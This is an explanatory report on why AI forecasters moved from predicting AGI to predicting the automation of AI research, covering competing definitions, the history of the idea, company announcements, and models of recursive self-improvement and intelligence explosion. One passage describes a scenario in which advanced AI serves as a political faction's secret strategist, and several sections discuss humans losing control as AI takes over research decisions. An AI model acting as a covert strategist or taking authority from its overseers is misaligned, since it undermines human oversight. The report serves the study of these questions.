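# Why forecasters now watch for automated AI research more than for AGI

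## What do "AGI" and "automated AI research" mean as events to forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades, AI forecasters tried to predict when it would arrive. Many now watch instead for the automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do the research and engineering that improves AI, with little or no slowdown if the human staff left. They expect this to happen before AI can do everything humans can, and they expect AI progress to speed up sharply once it happens.

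Both terms are loosely defined, and forecasts change with the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

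A forecast can turn out right or wrong only if the event has an observable condition, a clear threshold, and someone able to judge whether it was met. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had one, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The condition is observable enough, but the threshold is soft because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. By OpenAI's own figures, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also judged the result itself, and met the goal "according to its own metrics", as Fortune (2026) put it. The announcement may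 still be true, but an outsider who had bet against it would have had no way to dispute the result.

### AGI under four definitions

The most familiar definition of AGI is Wikipedia's, which describes AI that would "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra quotes both in Planned Obsolescence and treats them as similar, though Wikipedia's is about mental abilities and OpenAI's is about paid work.

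*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It tests AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories.

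The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly given up the word AGI and uses narrower terms. Its nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its model, the group uses a hypothetical test of whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI would not have to do all those jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies.

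| Definition | Whom the AI must match | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually all cognitive tasks | Humans in general | No agreed test |
| Most economically valuable work | Human workers | Evidence that AI can replace them across the economy |
| Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | A score of 100% on adapted psychological tests |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Ability to take over 95% of US remote jobs |

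One system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that forgot every evening what it had learned that day, but worked well enough from written notes to outperform people at most paid work, could meet OpenAI's definition but never score above 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. An AI that matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities would be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but fall far short of TED-AI, since a well-educated adult cannot stand in for a leading tax lawyer or chip designer. The definitions also differ on physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, and TED-AI covers only remote jobs, but much economically valuable work consists of lifting, building and repairing things. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a definition by Demis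 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for covering cognitive tasks and so seeming to exclude physical ones such as locomotion.

People already disagree in this way about current systems. When the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, Cotra disagreed because it still could not do some useful things people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. The result for the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone,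 so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it seems right that better evidence about what AI can do will not settle an argument about which abilities ought to count.

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI". In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposes a milestone that is easier to picture: a population of AI systems that could survive, copy itself and grow indefinitely without humans.

### What an AI researcher does, and what it would mean to automate it

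Automated AI research has many parts, though it sounds more concrete than AGI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long mathematical problems. On Monday she has to decide whether the idea is worth the computing time, which other projects also need. Then she designs a trial that trains one small model on the old mix and one on the new, with everything else kept equal. Writing the code, debugging it and assembling the data might take until Wednesday. The training runs use many machines, and somebody has to watch them because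 machines fail and training can go wrong halfway. By Friday she has results, and she has to judge whether the new mix really helped or some test questions leaked into the training data, and whether the gain would hold in a model a hundred times larger. If she believes the result, she writes it up and argues for including the change in the company's next big training run.

Some of this is engineering, and some is what people in the field call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and judging what their results mean. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

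Automating coding takes care of the middle of that week and leaves Monday and Friday to people. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this milestone the Automated Coder (AC) and defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a more technical definition, in which an AI placed in a present-day company, with 5% of the computing power and no human coders, gets as much coding done as the humans would without AI. Under either definition, human engineers may still be useful, but losing them would be a smaller loss than losing the AI.

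Automating AI research requires automating research taste as well as coding. The same group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI that fully automates coding and matches the research taste of the company's best human researcher.

A company whose AI could do all of its research might still keep a person to sign off on each new model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having AI agents do the work, review it, and make decisions, such as what to investigate and whether to approve an expensive training run. It counts the handoff as complete only when the agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three.

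Automation today is partial in all these respects. Anthropic grades its own work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, which corresponds to level 4. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the same figures. Separate Claude models did the grading, so outsiders again have little they can check. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% as a sign that important high-level decisions are passing to AI agents. That seems too strong, because at level 4 a person still supervises and approves the output, and they describe decision-making as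 the least advanced part of the handoff.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A forecast of automated research has to specify how little humans must contribute before the research counts as automated. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a scale for any sector of the economy, based on how much output would fall if the people disappeared and how much it would fall if the machines did.

Farming shows why one needs both, since machinery can be enormously valuable and still be unable to farm on its own. Yields would probably drop by well over 90% without tractors, weeders and harvesters, and they would drop by 100% without people, because nobody would be there to run the machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

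In Cotra's terms, a sector reaches adequacy when AI can first keep it going without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing all the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner can do no better than defer to the computer on every move.

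Her definition of full automation of AI research sets a somewhat higher bar than parity. AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The table compares the grades, with the pace of people and AI together set at 100. The farming row follows Cotra's estimate, and the other figures are invented examples.

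| Situation | Pace without the people | Pace without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 20 |
| Parity | 40 | 30 |
| Full automation by Cotra's threshold | 80 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

The Automated Coder milestone is parity in coding alone. A company could therefore reach it, and even reach parity in research as a whole, and still lose more than half its speed if its human staff left.

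Cotra rightly calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", but with a number two forecasters can at least find out whether they disagree about the future or only about words. It is harder to observe whether a milestone has been reached. No company will fire its whole technical staff as a test, so forecasters have to rely on surveys, experiments on individual tasks and the opinions of insiders. Adequacy is the hardest milestone to observe, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely manage it, so it might pass unnoticed. Cotra thought in 2026 that AI had probably not reached it yet, and that a company run by AI agents alone would come to a halt within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn otherwise.

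### The vocabulary of acceleration

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, an uplift of 4x. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Uplift on a whole job is smaller than uplift on one task if AI speeds up the rest of the job less. For example, if a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the researcher finishes the week's work about 1.8 times as fast.

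Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half as much calculation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model writes training code for its successor, which then writes better code for the model after that. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. That has not happened yet, but RSI in the looser sense, where AI only has to help, is well under way.

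The loop might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress is so fast that years of advances arrive in months. A modest example would be five years of progress at the 2025 pace in a single year. If better algorithms drove the explosion on a fixed stock of chips, it would be a software-only acceleration. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. An explosion could also come before full automation, since, as Epoch AI notes, AI would probably help researchers substantially before then.

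Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that a weak definition of AGI distorts this measure, because the earlier someone declares AGI, the longer the takeoff seems. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, would happen in one calendar year, measured at the old human pace.

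This report examines the claim that full automation of AI research is a more important event to forecast than AGI, because it would probably set off a rapid takeoff before AI could do everything humans can. Some critics reply that the two events coincide, since only a general intelligence could do all of a researcher's job. Others think automating ordinary work across the economy matters more than anything that happens inside a few AI companies. Still others think physical production matters most, because AI that cannot build chips, robots and power plants will still need people, however good its research becomes.

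## How did forecasters come to turn from AGI to automated AI research?

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is nearly as old as AI. For most of that time, people expected the speed-up to come from machines that were already better than humans at everything, so they tried to predict when such machines would arrive. Most of the shift to forecasting automated AI research happened between 2020 and 2025, in the work of a few people who read and commented on one another's drafts. AI companies publicly adopted the new target at the end of that period.

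*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to the 1950s. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described a way this could happen, and in 1965 he wrote the version of the argument that people still quote.

In the passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine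 before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was better than people at this, but bad at writing sonnets or cross-examining witnesses, would start the same loop. Good didn't draw that conclusion, because he had defined his machine as better than people at everything, and a forecaster who followed his definition would wait for a machine with all of those abilities.

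### Forecasting an effect on the economy

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI" rather than general ability in her *Draft report on AI timelines*. She explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that the term meant one or more AI systems that had an unprecedentedly large impact on the world, whatever form they took.

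She defined transformative AI more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She based the tenfold increase on the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% a year after 1850. Today's economy grows at 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise that to 20–30%, fast enough to double the economy in under four years. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050.

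This avoided having to define general intelligence, since a collection of narrow systems would qualify if its effect was big enough. But it tied the forecast to economic growth. In December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, objected in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth was the wrong thing to watch. He cared about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought there was a good chance it would come years before growth sped up.

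He reasoned that both events are delayed effects of advances in AI. One set of abilities speeds up the economy after some lag, and another, perhaps different, set leads to a point of no return after its own lag. Anyone who treats the first event as a stand-in for the second has to show that the abilities are closely related and the lags similar, and nobody had shown that. For example, an AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Speeding up the whole economy could also require designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms, which takes years.

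Kokotajlo listed nine ways for the point of no return to come first. In the eighth, which involved automated research, research tools improve so fast that people build several better and more dangerous generations before the first tools able to raise growth have done so. As a historical parallel, he noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Someone in Asia or Africa who had watched only world output would have had no warning. Kokotajlo advised against relying heavily on the analogy.

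Cotra defined transformative AI by what the software *would* do to growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI could therefore count as transformative before anyone had deployed it, so the objection's point about the slow building of factories matters little for her definition. The point about different abilities does apply to it. Some people argued that powerful AI must be far off because it had not yet shown up in the growth figures, and the whole objection applies to them.

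The point of no return, which Kokotajlo proposed instead, might pass years before anyone noticed, and two people who bet on its date could not settle the bet. He accepted this sort of vagueness. He wrote of his own loose definition of a slow takeoff that he would rather work to sharpen a definition of the right thing than have a precise definition of the wrong one. But a forecaster who agreed with him still needed an event that came earlier than growth and that somebody could recognize.

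### From all of science to AI research

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI*, part of a series on his blog Cold Takes. He focused on what he called PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA might be a single system or many, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors, and others managing the rest. Karnofsky said it could fall short of AGI and still be enough to make this the most important century in history.

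Karnofsky reasoned that human minds are the scarce ingredient in innovation and that the human population grows slowly, whereas AI researchers could be copied. They would find better and cheaper ways to make more AI researchers, who would have more ideas in turn. Good's argument required a machine better than the cleverest human, but Karnofsky thought that AI merely as good as people at making more of itself could set off explosive progress, because there would be so much of it. Later writers kept this lower threshold.

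Karnofsky used Cotra's model to estimate when PASTA might arrive. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, using the human brain as one guide, and then when somebody could afford that much. He could reuse it because it includes few assumptions about what the AI would do once trained, so the forecast changed less in 2021 than the name of its target did.

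In August 2022, Cotra changed what she was forecasting. She had been picturing an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough for AI to do most machine learning research and engineering, because AI that made AI research many times faster would soon produce AI that could do the rest. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to about one.

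This was a lower bar, because one field should be easier to automate than all of them. Cotra also stopped thinking that the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, since a system with a great deal of coding practice might accelerate AI research without that ability. When she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance and put the lower bar first. At least one reader objected that AI research depends on computing power as much as on labor, so replacing the human researchers might not speed it up much, and forecasters still disagree about this.

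Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built the same thought into a model. Davidson still forecast AGI, which he defined as AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. But the main question was how long it would take to get there from AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The answer came from a distance and a speed:

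1. Davidson guessed that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that could do 20% of the tasks.
2. If humans did all the research, the effective compute in the largest training runs would grow about threefold a year. At that speed, a factor of 10,000 takes about eight years.
3. A more careful treatment of human investment, with its bottlenecks, lengthened this to about twelve years.
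4. Letting AI take over a growing share of the work, including research on chips and algorithms, shortened it to about five.
5. Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gave a median of about three.

Partial automation therefore cut the time required by more than half, and all of that speedup came before AGI. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same assumptions about how much training AGI would take. Help from AI was one of several reasons for the difference.

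The individual numbers deserve little weight. Davidson thought the factor of 10,000 could plausibly be anything from 10 to 100 million, and described his own probabilities as "massively in flux". He also assumed, as an input to the model, that research on chips and algorithms is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The order of events was the part that lasted. In Davidson's model, AI becomes able to do everything partly because it has already taken over much of the research, whereas in Good's argument, AI takes over the design of AI because it has become better than people at everything.

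### Dates for coders and researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It argued that AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that automating this one job would be enough to lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner still used the term AGI for such a system.

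The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, separated AGI from automated AI research. It imagines the next few years month by month, and milestones in AI research drive the plot. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, and superintelligence by the end of the year. The fictional company at the center of the story announces in July, as part of a product launch, that it has achieved AGI, but by then its AI has been speeding up its research for months.

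Other forecasters made the same substitution with less explanation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) refers to an AGI timeline in its title but gives probabilities for "full automation of AI R&D". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't use the word AGI in its title.

### Companies adopt the target

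AI companies had wanted an automated researcher long before they gave a date for one. The Information reported in 2025 that companies like OpenAI had long regarded it as a "holy grail". In public, though, they talked about AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". In between, investors and officials had begun to call AGI overhyped, and in August OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing after the build-up.

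During a livestream on October 28, 2025, someone asked Altman when AGI would happen. He answered that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting several years. He said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". The exchange, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), is an unusually clear example of the shift, because Altman answered a question about AGI with a date for an automated researcher.

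The definition was still changing a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision", which is a weaker goal than full automation. On the same day the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the current pace of progress to be sustainable into recursive self-improvement, and feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

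The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) read both posts that day and joked in a short note about recursive self-improvement (RSI), "I think it's their new AGI." He pointed out that one of the posts used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out, as companies had come to do with "AGI". RSI has looser and stricter senses, so it is open to some of the same confusion as AGI.

Anthropic talked this way too. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", though not yet self-improving AI. By the summer of 2026, few ideas were exciting AI experts as much as RSI, according to Der Spiegel (2026). Some researchers thought RSI was a bad goal. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, called self-improvement "fraught with danger" and wanted the field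 to build AI that does research together with people. Their argument was about what to build, so forecasters who share their view can still watch for RSI.

### Why the target changed

The simplest explanation, that the argument persuaded people, is probably right for the early forecasters. Karnofsky and Cotra gave their reasons when they changed their targets in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and they then had little to gain commercially from choosing one milestone over another. Changing targets also meant that Cotra had to revise a forecast she had spent more than a year building.

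These writers did not reach the argument separately, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it would be if they had. Cotra, Karnofsky and Davidson all worked at Open Philanthropy. Davidson's report credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of its core ideas, and Cotra thanked Shulman for discussions of the lower bar. The people Davidson thanks for feedback include Cotra, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

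A second explanation is that "AGI" lost any specific meaning. Goldman traces the phrase to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could stand in for human intelligence in industrial or military work. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularized the term in the early 2000s. Voss defined it as a system that could learn to reliably do any cognitive task "that a competent human can", and others later raised the standard from a competent person to any expert. Changing the name doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* still has to infer from the company's descriptions what such an AI could automate before assessing the prediction.

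This gave forecasters a reason to move away from AGI, and Karnofsky said he wanted to shed some of the baggage of that debate. But it doesn't explain why they chose automated research, which is also hard to define. Forecasters who only wanted a clearer target could have stayed with economic growth, which statistical offices already measure, or picked a share of jobs automated, so those who chose automated research must have had another reason.

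Progress in coding may be a third reason for the shift. Coding is a large part of AI research, and the part AI has learned fastest. METR measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model can complete it about half the time. In early 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had based forecasts on figures like these, and about a month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

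Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* went further, predicting that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software projects that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the expected project length drops to hours or days of a person's work.

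Results like these made automated research look close. They also gave forecasters data to extrapolate, which they had largely lacked for AGI. The AI Futures Project's original model, for example, used METR's coding horizons to estimate when its Automated Coder would arrive. A more cynical explanation is that forecasters may have turned to automated research simply because they had data for it.

The dates don't fit that explanation very well. When Cotra lowered her bar in 2022, she thought coding models could help with parts of a researcher's work only "a little bit". The 2025 Redwood post described that year's progress as disappointing and cut the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but kept the same milestone. So progress in coding seems to explain why the idea spread so quickly in 2025 and 2026 better than why anyone had it in the first place.

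That leaves the companies, which may have preferred a goal they could define themselves, as Altman more or less said. OpenAI also had a particular reason to find the word AGI awkward. According to Goldman, as of August 2025 OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to have the clause removed. Goldman also cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI. A company in that position can't use the word loosely, but it can set its own research goal, choose the test and announce the result.

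Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a harsher version of this point. He told Goldman that Altman had called AGI unhelpful to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. Tegmark compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

The charge has some force for the summer of 2025, when Altman was playing down the term "AGI" and had not yet put a date on anything else. Legislators can't easily write rules for something that the industry says has no clear meaning. But later events count against the charge. An AI that does AI research is, if anything, more alarming than AGI, so a company that wanted regulators to relax probably wouldn't choose to promise it. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full RSI, and that the law should require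 it and other companies to track their progress toward RSI in public. This would be mild regulation, and a company might ask for it partly to avoid something stricter, but the new vocabulary still gives regulators something to ask about.

The company explanations can't account for the forecasters' switch, because forecasters had changed their target years before Altman's livestream. Most likely, forecasters switched first because of the argument, and coding progress then made their milestone look close enough for companies to put a date on it. Problems with the term AGI help explain why OpenAI switched publicly when it did.

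### How complete the change is

Forecasters have only partly turned from AGI to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder, but it still forecasts TED-AI, its nearest equivalent to AGI. It has good reason to forecast both, because a date for automated research is an estimate of when an acceleration might begin, and people also want to know when AI will be able to do everything else.

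OpenAI hasn't given up the term AGI either. Its September 2026 post on automated research opens with "For AGI to benefit all of humanity". In an April notice for a talk by its leaders, OpenAI (2026) introduced Joshua Achiam as the head of a team that explains and promotes the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. In OpenAI's account, then, the automated researcher is a step toward AGI. Goldman found that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", though they disagreed about whether this meant believing that AGI is imminent or just that models will keep improving.

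Writers for a general audience tend to use both ideas. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* refers back to Good and concludes that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. But it also suggests that what is missing may be AGI, meaning flexible reasoning that carries over from one field to another. If that is right, AI would have to become general before it could take over AI research, and the forecasters' new target would be much the same as the old one.

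## Why might automating AI research alone set off a rapid takeoff?

Forecasters who chose the new target think AI can take over AI research first and become general afterwards. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers.
2. The work needs no robots and only some of the skills people have, so AI could do all of it and still be bad at many other things.
3. Once AI can do the work, a company can run as many copies of its AI researcher as its chips allow.
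4. The extra labor speeds up the search for better algorithms.
5. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, so the search speeds up again.
6. AI picks up the abilities it still lacks as a result of this loop, so it doesn't need them before the loop starts.

An AI researcher mostly needs a computer and access to a data center, while biologists have to grow cells and wait for patients to recover. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give further reasons to expect AI to take over AI research before most other jobs in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Many results in the field have a clear measure of success, the first company to automate the work would gain a large advantage, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff work. The claim that the job needs only some human skills is more doubtful, because deciding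 what to try next may draw on everything a person knows.

AI research is unusual because its results can improve the systems that do the research. A better training method could produce a better AI researcher, which a company could put to work almost immediately, whereas discovering a better battery wouldn't make an automated chemist better at chemistry. Better chips would help too, but chip factories take years to build, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

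### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the argument is the best known. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of *Situational Awareness*. He thought the loop could start without robotics, which might lag for years. He also pointed out that some of the biggest advances had been simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

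He estimated that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He expected tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's prices for its GPT-4 Turbo model, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens would match an hour's thinking by somewhat under 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left enough to match roughly 100 million people.

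The weakest assumption here is that a token of AI thought is worth as much as a token of human thought. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that the first AI able to do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They don't expect this to last, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability has been halving about every six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems, the chips a single leading company has now could supply the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more. Such a company employs thousands of human researchers.

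Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold in ten years. The 100 million automated researchers he envisaged would supply several hundred thousand times as much labor as the few hundred people at a leading company, but he expected only a tenfold speed-up, so his argument allows for most of that labor to be wasted.

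Supporters sometimes argue that if a company had a tenth as many researchers, or if its researchers thought a tenth as fast, progress would presumably slow down a lot, so more and faster researchers should speed it up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because other things can limit output once there are enough workers. A restaurant that lost nine tenths of its cooks would serve far fewer meals, but one that hired ten times as many cooks for the same kitchen would not serve ten times as many meals. In AI research, the supply of chips for experiments is a similar limit, though how tightly it limits progress is a separate dispute.

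Aschenbrenner's dates are now partly open to checking. Besides his main forecast of automated research by the end of 2027, he gave a slower schedule, in which the last parts of the job take longer to automate:

- In 2026–27, AI becomes almost an automated engineer, with blind spots elsewhere, and speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027–28, AI can do more than 90% of the research and speeds up progress at least threefold.
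- In 2028–29, progress runs at ten times the old pace or more and leads to superintelligence.

At the end of 2026, the first stage looks about right. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. For the faster schedule to hold, full automation would have to arrive within about a year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, which fits the slower schedule better.

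### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automating AI research might not lead to an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Eth and Davidson give a simple example of automated AI research. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

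Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed keeps rising by half each time. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Progress speeds up even though ideas still get harder to find, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

Researchers sum up this race in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work anyone has ever put into the problem. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research labor a fixed stock of chips can supply, and let R be cumulative effort. The condition for acceleration then takes three steps:

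1. By the definition of r, A is proportional to R^r.
2. Once AI does all the research, R grows at a speed proportional to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor.
3. Together these make A's percentage growth rate proportional to A^(1 − 1/r).

When r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so software improves faster the better it gets. When r is 1, growth is steady. When r is less than 1, growth slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months.

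| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
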